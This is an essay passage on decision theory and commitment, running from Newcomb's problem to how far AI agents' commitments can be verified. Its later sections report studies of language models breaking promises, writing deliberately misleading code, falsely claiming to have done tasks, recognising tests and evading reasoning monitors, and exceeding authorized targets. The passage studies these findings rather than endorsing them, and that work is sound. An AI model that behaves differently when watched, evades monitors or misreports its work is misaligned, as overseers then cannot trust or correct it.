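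Evidential decision theory already uses these two probabilities. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains that Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory uses a table of the probability of each state given each act, so it can represent the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxing and two-boxing. An evidential decision theorist who knew the figures in the second row would be indifferent between the two choices.

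Wolpert and Benford argue that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. In their analysis, the one-boxer treats the probability of each prediction given each choice as fixed and then chooses, while the two-boxer assumes that the choice and the prediction are independent. These are different problems, and we can't tell from Newcomb's story which one the agent faces. They are right that a predictor's good record can't show which it is. But accuracy still matters in the one-boxer's version, where one-boxing is best only if the predictor is accurate enough.

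Even the two conditional probabilities are not enough to tell whether a predictor rewards commitment. Suppose that half of all agents are mathematicians, 99% of whom one-box, and half are economists, 99% of whom two-box. A predictor that looks only at people's profession fills the box for every mathematician and no economist. It then fills the box for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, the same rates as the mechanical predictor. But an economist who commits to one-boxing still finds the box empty and gets nothing, instead of the $1,000 from two-boxing.

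Commitment is beneficial only if the disposition itself influences the prediction. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) shows that if someone changed the decision theory people follow, a theory that recommends one-boxing would do better only if the change raised the probability of a full box by more than $1,000/$1,000,000. The change might affect predictions based on eye movements, body language or brain activity, but it would not affect those based on age, sex or education.

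### A small chance of perfect sight

In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) also treats the predictor as a player who wants to be right, but his result is much more favorable to one-boxers. His game has three steps.

1. The predictor puts $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box.
2. The agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did.
3. With probability *p*, the predictor sees the choice and can change the contents of the box to match it. Otherwise, the contents stay as they are.

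If the predictor sees the agent take both boxes, it makes sure the opaque one is empty. An agent that two-boxes gains $1,000 for certain but loses $1,000,000 with probability *p*, so one-boxing is optimal if *p* is at least 0.001. In Weber's model, the predictor knows how likely the agent thinks it is to be seen, so it can work out the agent's choice and fill the box at the start. The agent one-boxes with certainty and gets $1,000,000.

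This is consistent with Bagwell's result. A one in 500 chance of being seen is enough to support certain one-boxing, although a reading that is right 99.9% of the time is not, because Weber's predictor never mistakes a one-boxer for a two-boxer. When it fails to see the choice, it knows that it has failed, as with the blank signals discussed earlier. So if it sees two-boxing, it can't dismiss this as an error, as a predictor with a small constant error rate could.

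Suppose each of these failures produces a coin-flip result that looks like a real reading, as in the earlier example. With *p* at 0.002, the predictor's readings would be right 50.1% of the time. That would be just accurate enough for a mechanical predictor to reward commitment, but a strategic predictor who was certain that the player would one-box would ignore the readings.

Weber's predictor is right every time in equilibrium, whether or not the agent one-boxes. When *p* is below 0.001, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, as the predictor expected. Weber also considers agents whose beliefs about *p* the predictor cannot see. If these beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one agent in a thousand two-boxes, so a predictor that knows nothing about any particular agent can be right 99.9% of the time.

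The third step is the main weakness of this as a solution to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor may change the contents after the agent chooses, the choice can affect the money, and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing too. Nozick's puzzle arises because the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses. Weber says *p* measures how far the *predictor* is from being committed to its first decision, and points out that the agent benefits from the predictor's inability to commit.

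The calculation can still apply to an agent's commitment if the observation happens earlier. Suppose the predictor has a chance *p* of seeing, without error, a disposition that the agent can no longer change, and otherwise sees nothing. The threshold is still 0.001, and the contents of the box are fixed before the agent chooses.

### Cournot and Stackelberg readings of the problem

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, compare the two answers to the two duopoly models. A two-boxer takes the prediction as given, much as a Cournot firm takes its rival's output as given. A one-boxer assumes that if it were going to choose differently, the predictor would have foreseen this and acted differently, much as a Stackelberg leader allows for the follower's response. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because a Stackelberg follower responds after the leader moves,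 while the predictor responds in advance to a move it anticipates. They do not suppose that the choice changes the past.

Fourny and colleagues' theory applies the one-boxer's reasoning to games in which every player can predict the others perfectly and everyone knows it. In one example, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does and she cooperates, both get 1. If he does and she cheats, she gets 2 and he gets −1. In the usual analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter doesn't trust her. In their analysis, Mary reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and not trusted her, so she would not have the opportunity. She therefore cooperates, and both get 1.

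Rewarding cooperation takes a much more accurate predictor than rewarding one-boxing does. Suppose that Peter reads Mary's disposition correctly with probability *a* and mechanically acts on his reading. A cooperative Mary averages *a*, and a dishonest one averages 2(1 − *a*), so being cooperative is better for her only if *a* is above two thirds. The very large prize in Newcomb's problem makes it seem that almost any skill at prediction is enough.

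The two readings also make different claims about the predictor. The Stackelberg-like reading is correct for a mechanical predictor, which would probably have left the box empty if the agent had been a two-boxer. It fails for a strategic predictor who is certain of one-boxing, since that predictor would have filled the box even for a two-boxer. Fourny and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming perfect prediction, so the predictor can't dismiss a sign of two-boxing as an error. Their one-boxer thus needs the same assumption as Stackelberg's leader, and a slight chance of error threatens both.

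### Wanting to be a one-boxer and choosing one box

Many philosophers would accept everything said so far about mechanical predictors and still recommend two-boxing. Commitment explains why someone would want to be a one-boxer, but not why one-boxing is rational once the boxes are filled. At that point, an agent who is still free to choose can take another $1,000 at no cost.

David Lewis defended this view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named after the question one-boxers use to taunt two-boxers. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in their boxes when they chose. He wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Schwarz adds that someone who has really bound themselves to one-boxing makes no decision when the time comes, but carries out the plan like an automaton. Their behavior therefore cannot show that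 one-boxing is a rational decision.

One reply is that an agent can do equally well by acting as it *would have* wanted to bind itself, even if it never had the chance to do so. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make this point in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They illustrate it with a version in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. At 99% accuracy, agents who follow this rule average $990,010, since they take the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory take both boxes whatever they see, and average $11,000. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, recommends the rule because of its higher average payoff. The theory selects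 the way of deciding that would have the best results, instead of the act that would.

This reply shows that the rule is profitable, which Lewis did not deny. The remaining dispute is whether rationality applies to rules or to individual acts, and larger winnings cannot settle it. Parfit took the second view, arguing that it can be irrational to act on a useful disposition. The drawback of the first view is easy to see in the transparent version, where the agent sees $1,001,000 and knowingly leaves $1,000 of it behind.

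Viger, Hoefer and Viger instead question whether the choice is separate from what the predictor saw. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective even though the ball is already in flight. A rational person's intentions fit together over time, so the same psychology produces both the prediction and the choice. This is a good account of someone who has already planned to one-box, but it is less convincing for someone who first considers the problem with the boxes in front of them, since that person has no earlier plan to follow through.

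Schwarz also doubts that being a one-boxer pays in general. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million in the opaque box only for people who would *two-box* in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. With 99% accuracy in both cases, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem and $980,000 less in the revenge version. Someone who might face either problem should therefore want to be a one-boxer only if the original is more likely.

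A reader argues in a comment on Schwarz's post that it is much more likely, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. Schwarz responds that real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation, so these situations may not have the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. The comment is still a reasonable answer to the revenge case. It gives a reason to want to be disposed to cooperate with people who can judge one's character, though not necessarily to leave money in boxes.

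The objection about rationality also affects what a strategic predictor does. If every agent remains free to reconsider and Lewis's argument convinces them all, they will all two-box. A predictor who knows this will leave the opaque box empty for every agent, whatever its readings. The commitment explanation therefore works only if some agents cannot reconsider or do not want to, and the predictor can recognize them.

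### What evidence would show that commitment is at work

An experiment that changes one part of the situation at a time could show that a real case has the causal structure the commitment explanation needs, but a long list of correct predictions would not. MacDermott and colleagues describe how randomly assigning either acts or decision rules would reveal the effects of each.

An experimenter could measure the effect of the act by waiting until the prediction was over and then randomly assigning each person to take one box or two. The predictor must be unable to foresee these assignments. If people told to take two boxes found the opaque box empty more often than people told to take one, something would be changing the contents after the choice, as in Weber's game. One-boxing would then pay even without an earlier commitment.

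To measure the effect of the disposition, the experimenter would have to assign it *before* the prediction, for example by training some people to be firm one-boxers and others to be firm two-boxers. The predictor could examine everyone as usual but would not know who received which training. If the commitment explanation is right, the trained one-boxers should find a full box more often than the trained two-boxers, by more than 0.1 percentage points. If neither experiment shows a difference, the predictor's success probably comes from background traits, like the professions in the earlier example.

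The experimenter would also have to check that people trained to one-box do so when the boxes are in front of them. If many of them take both boxes instead, the predictor may be responding to a sign of commitment that people can show without being committed.

The number of people the experimenter needs depends on the predictor. With a 99% accurate mechanical predictor, a few dozen would be enough, because nearly all one-boxers and almost no two-boxers would find the million. In the equilibrium where most agents one-box, a strategic predictor leaves the box empty for only about 1 in 990 two-boxers and 1 in 98,000 one-boxers, so the experimenter would need thousands of two-boxers to see a few empty boxes.

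Training many people would also change the population, and a strategic predictor who learned of this would change its behavior. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two kinds of predictor by telling the predictor that nearly everyone in the next group is a one-boxer and seeing what it does after a "two-boxer" reading. A mechanical predictor would still leave the box empty, while a strategic one would start filling it.

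Where experiments are impossible, the best substitute is to compare people who differ in disposition but are alike in everything else the predictor could know. An economist who has become a committed one-boxer is more informative than a mathematician who always was one. If the predictor fills the box for such economists about as often as for other one-boxers, it is probably detecting the disposition itself.

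## AI agents whose commitments can be partly verified

An AI agent is software, so other people may be able to read its code, copy it, or run it in an invented situation to see what it does. Few observers can do any of this with a human being. The checks are usually incomplete, and the value of a commitment depends on how they fail.

### Programs that read each other

The limiting case is *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. Two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*). With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 2 each.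 A player who submits a different program against it gets at most 1, because it then defects.

This set-up removes most of the difficulties discussed so far. Each side sees the other's whole plan instead of a single action, reading is free and always accurate, and the code a program reads is the code the other side runs.

It also binds both sides, which protects cooperation against small errors. Like the constrained maximizers who defect after every bad sign, copies of this program remain an equilibrium even if each sometimes unknowingly misreads the other, as long as this happens less than a third of the time. In Bagwell's game, a follower who believes a false alarm does worse as a result, and so learns to ignore alarms. But a program that defects after a false alarm does better than if it had cooperated, so its owner has no reason to change it. A person who reads an agent's code imperfectly,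 and then freely chooses the best response to what the agent will do, is in the same position as Bagwell's follower.

Requiring identical code is fragile in another way, because two programs that differ by one space will defect against each other. Later researchers have designed programs that simulate each other or prove things about each other instead of comparing text.

### Paying to simulate the other side

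In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study games in which only one player can inspect the other, and must pay to do so. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice declines, neither gains anything. Without inspection, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines.

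Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI for $7,000 and learn what it will do. She trusts it only if the simulation shows it cooperating. As with the costly observation discussed earlier, the AI always cooperating cannot be an equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying to check. The game has a mixed equilibrium instead.

1. Trusting blindly costs Alice $100,000 more than walking out when the AI defects. If it defects 7% of the time, this risk costs her $7,000 on average, exactly the price of a simulation, so she is willing to do either.
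2. A defecting AI earns $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. If she trusts blindly one time in six, defecting earns $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.
3. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

Cheaper simulation makes the AI defect less, though Alice simulates no more often. At a price of $1,000, the AI defects 1% of the time, and Alice still simulates five times in six. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive for Alice to trust the AI at all.

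With the same payoffs, we can see how other kinds of inspection would work. The second and third rows below come from applying the earlier results on blank signals and silent errors to Alice's problem.

| Alice's inspection | AI cooperates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain | Is there also an equilibrium where Alice walks out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and perfect | 100% | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |
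| Free, fails visibly 10% of the time | 100% | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Free, silently wrong 1% of the time | 99.7% | $24,700 | $24,800 | Yes |
| Perfect, costs $7,000 | 93% | $16,250 | $25,000 | Yes |

Unlike the follower in the running example, Alice benefits from being able to see the commitment. Kovařík and his co-authors prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources allows an equilibrium that is better for both players.

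Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of the paper's examples, two people could start a profitable business, one of whom would then protect the earnings with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate that choice, the first will expect theft and refuse to start the business.

The Bobble result requires the simulation to reveal what the AI will do, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal only the probability of each action. With the payoffs above, Bobble could then build an AI that defects just under 20% of the time. If Alice simulated it, she would still trust it but would gain almost nothing, so she would not pay for the simulation.

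### A noisy measure of similarity

Agents may be able to tell how alike they are without reading each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which two people each submit a policy. Each policy observes one number, the difference between the two policies plus random noise, and cooperates if that number is at or below its threshold.

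Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one owner lowers their policy's threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, and that policy cooperates 80% of the time while the other cooperates 90% of the time. Defecting more often raises the owner's average payoff by 0.2, but the other policy's defections lower it by 0.3, so the owner loses 0.1 overall.

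The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as the owner's, so responsiveness is one half. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as the other side's cooperation is worth at least twice what a side gives up by cooperating.

Full cooperation is possible here because the noise never exceeds 1, so two policies with a threshold of 1 always cooperate with each other. Noise that follows a bell curve has no such limit. When the other side's cooperation is worth exactly twice what a player gives up by cooperating, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that thresholds cannot be higher than the most common value of the noise. With a bell curve, each policy then cooperates at most half the time, even if the noise is tiny. With the payoffs of 3 and 1 above, the same calculation allows cooperation about 95% of the time. As in Bagwell's theorem, shrinking the errors does not help, but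 here some cooperation survives without anyone randomizing between policies.

The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn such policies, in a version of the game where cooperating is a complicated task. Each player received −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. When each network learned only to do its best against the other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. Agents can therefore sustain this kind of cooperation while they keep learning, but they seem to need help to reach it, such as this initial training.

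### Disclosing private information on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton add facts that only one side knows. In their example, two countries are close to war over a territory, and one has an army that may be weak or strong. Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack, so the country keeps them out. If its army is strong but its rival thinks this unlikely, they fight a war that both could have avoided.

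A *conditional* disclosure solves this. The country's commitment device admits inspectors only if the rival's device already commits the rival to accept an agreed division and leave the weak point alone. If the rival has any other device, the country reveals nothing and punishes the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it.

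A player in this model can withhold a disclosure but cannot falsify it. Withholding resembles a blank signal, but the player chooses when to send it, so a refusal to disclose may be suspicious in a way that a failed observation is not. If everyone can disclose safely and without burden, everyone tends to reveal what they know, because staying silent would draw suspicion. This no longer holds when disclosure is burdensome, when some players are unable to disclose, or when disclosure exposes something like the weak point.

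The devices recognize each other without error. The model relaxes the assumption that players know each other's private information, but still assumes that they observe commitments perfectly, which Bagwell questioned. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve, and wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked these abilities.

### Language models as readers of code

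Until recently, work on program equilibrium was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can play games in which players can read each other's code. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

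The remaining 12% to 16% are silent errors, since a wrong answer looks like a right one. Newer models probably make fewer of them. But no one wrote these strategies to fool a reader, and someone who wants to be trusted has a reason to write misleading code.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games over ten rounds, and could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. Even with complete access to the opponent's code, programs examined it most in the first round and relied more on the history of play afterwards.

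### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They gave similarity as a score from 0% to 100% and ran ten trials for each decision. Without a score, every model but the oldest defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, and less often at higher scores.

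Kundu and colleagues model the score as the probability that the other player would change its move along with one's own. This is the same as responsiveness, and in their game it has to exceed one half, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. However, similarity does not guarantee responsiveness. Two programs that always defect are perfectly similar, but neither would change its move if the other did. Kundu and colleagues also treat a correlation between two choices as a reason to cooperate, which causal decision theorists reject.

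The models were poor judges of whether a score meant anything. Even when told that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when it was high. Only two of the five models in this test mostly discounted such scores, and those two still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

When the researchers calculated real similarity scores, the payoffs depended heavily on what the scores were based on. Mutual defection had a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 2. Scores based on agreement about moral questions led to an average payoff of 1.73, while scores based on answers to a very difficult exam were low and led to an average of 1.02. When the models judged their own similarity after reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they rated themselves as much more alike than their answers were, and the average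 rose to 1.62. Kundu and colleagues compare these results with those of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models. Similarity scores based on moral questions ranked second, behind binding contracts and just above mediation by a third party.

Several of these models acted on an uninformative signal, whereas Bagwell's follower ignores an informative one because it is already certain what the leader did. The models behaved more like mechanical predictors than strategic ones. The experiment does not test Bagwell's prediction directly, because that would require telling a model how often the signal is wrong and letting it learn what leaders usually do.

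### What a language model's promise is worth

A non-binding promise meets neither of Schelling's conditions, but people often keep such promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, played in groups of three to five. The researchers assigned each model's announcement. Each model saw everyone's announced action, including its own, and then chose privately. On average, the models broke 56.6% of these promises, which they had not chosen to make.

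A later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. In each of ten rounds, every agent in a group of five wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its promises, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

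Some agents that often broke their promises did so to the group's benefit. In a game where diners split a bill equally, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than GPT agents who ordered the expensive one. An observer who knew this pattern could predict Llama's orders well by expecting the opposite of what it announced. But in groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

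Some promises fail because the agent cannot carry them out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes. They sent 293 such requests to agents with different tools. In 45.9% of cases, four small open models with no tools and no information about their limits either made an impossible promise or falsely reported that they had done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%.

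An observer can sometimes tell from an agent's configuration, before the deadline arrives, that the agent cannot keep its promise. Tang and colleagues built an automatic checker that does this. It agreed fairly well with human judgments, and it flagged acceptable answers more often than it missed bad ones. However, an agent that is able to keep a promise may still break it.

### Four kinds of evidence about an agent

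Someone dealing with an AI agent today rarely has its full code and an exact way to interpret it. More often they have some combination of the kinds of evidence below. The last column is an inference from the theory, since the experiments above did not compare them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it fails | Closest earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of which model is running | That this agent is the one others examined | A missing proof is visible, but a change outside what the proof covers is not | Blank signals |
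| Behavioral tests | What the agent does in situations it takes to be like the test | Silently, and not always at random | Missed violations |
| Past conduct | What earlier versions did at earlier stakes | Silently | Reputation |
| Developer's statements | What the developer chose to report | Silently | An announcement without proof that it binds |

An observer may not know which model is running. Kovařík and his co-authors warn that the other side might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the same difficulties for commitments in general. A cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could in principle expose a substitution. A missing proof is the least damaging kind of failure because the observer knows it is missing.

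But the same weights can behave very differently in different settings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model with different safeguards against biological misuse. An early variant without the outer layer of safeguards rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A useful proof would therefore have to cover the agent's instructions, tools and safeguards as well as its weights. Even then, an observer could predict little about the agent's behavior from the proof alone. The proof would mainly let them apply test results and past records to the agent they are facing.

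**Behavioral tests.** Testers can observe an AI agent in hundreds of situations, far more than anyone could arrange for a human business partner. If the errors were independent, repeating the test would make them rare. A test that misses a bad agent 10% of the time would miss it three times in a row only 0.1% of the time.

Errors are not independent if the agent can tell when someone is testing it. According to Anthropic's technical report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra show about the model's behavior outside them. The model's successor showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation, according to the November system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests it was also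 better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose that one bad agent in ten recognizes every test of a certain kind and behaves well in it. Three such tests then miss 10% of bad agents, the same as one. More importantly, the bad agents that pass are the ones that would behave differently in real use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model may have learned to behave differently in situations that look artificial.

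In the Bobble example, suppose the AI would defect in reality but cooperates whenever it recognizes a simulation. Even if Alice simulates it every time, defecting earns Bobble $150,000 multiplied by the chance of recognition. This exceeds the $25,000 from honest cooperation once the AI recognizes more than one simulation in six. Alice then does best to walk out, however cheap simulation is. The one-in-six threshold comes from the model's payoffs and will be different for real agents and stakes.

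Observing an agent during real work avoids artificial situations. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside users have it work with tools. But such monitoring provides evidence only once the agent is in use, and OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model.

**Past conduct.** Thousands of copies of one model can quickly build up the long record that a reputation requires. But that record only helps predict behavior in similar situations. In the later experiment by Shi and colleagues, a perfect record in one game did not help observers predict the same model's behavior in another. An update can also change the agent without changing its name, which gives observers a reason to keep paying attention but makes the old record less informative.

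A further difficulty, Leskelä (2020) argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is that most agents would be honest while stakes are low, whatever they plan to do when stakes are high. A commenter replied that if low-stakes honesty is weak evidence for this reason, fewer agents will bother to fake it, which makes it stronger evidence again. The reply is sound where honesty requires a sacrifice, but if honesty requires almost none at low stakes, a dishonest agent has no reason to stop faking it.

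**Developers' statements.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched, called it the company's most aligned model. It also reported a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target. The previous model did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is much more informative than a general claim, but it is still a report about a test, and tests have limits. If a test like this had 100 cases, a model that overstepped 3% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

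A developer also chooses what to publish, so its admissions are more convincing than its praise for its own models. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Outsiders might take an omission as a sign of bad news, but the developer may instead be protecting trade secrets. Like the country that hides its weak point, such a developer might reveal more to inspectors who were bound not to misuse what they learned.

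### Are AI agents easier to believe than people?

DiGiovanni and Clifton think that computer systems could become much better than people at showing others how they work and at making complex conditional commitments. Leskelä is more doubtful, because systems that come out of large-scale training may be as hard to interpret as brains, unlike the AI systems with compact, readable goals imagined in early discussions. Two AI systems may also have very little in common, whereas people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judging one another. An agent could also arrange something harmful in its surroundings before making itself transparent, and inspecting the agent alone would not reveal it.

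The alternatives Leskelä considers have weaknesses too. A far more powerful system might judge everyone's intentions, but running it could take more resources than the agreements are worth. Simple automatic devices are easy to verify but cannot express most useful contracts. Agents could rely on chains of trust, in which A trusts B because they share components and B trusts C because they share a history. It is unclear how often such links would exist.

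Readers of Leskelä's essay suggested that agents could exchange code and simulate each other in situations that offer a chance to betray, without needing to understand each other's inner workings. One reader added that checking a neural network might be easier than hiding bad intentions in one, and that an agent could use a blockchain to commit itself to a particular network. This would address the risk that an agent shows one network and runs another. Later evidence on test awareness weakens the case for simulation, because a capable agent may notice that the chance to betray is staged.

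On current evidence, it is easier to verify what an AI agent is and can do than it is for a person, but it is not clear that the same holds for what the agent will do when it thinks the situation is real. This advantage could grow if researchers learn to read intentions directly from a network or build tests that an agent cannot distinguish from its ordinary work.

Leskelä also points out that verification usually requires the other side's help, and a target has little reason to help make a threat believable. Alice, for instance, gains from inspecting Bobble's AI and will pay to do so, whereas the follower in the running example would rather not be able to see the leader's move. Costly or voluntary verification should therefore help AI agents that offer mutually beneficial deals more than those that make threats. The exception is a threat carried out by a mechanism so simple that the target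 can hardly avoid understanding it.
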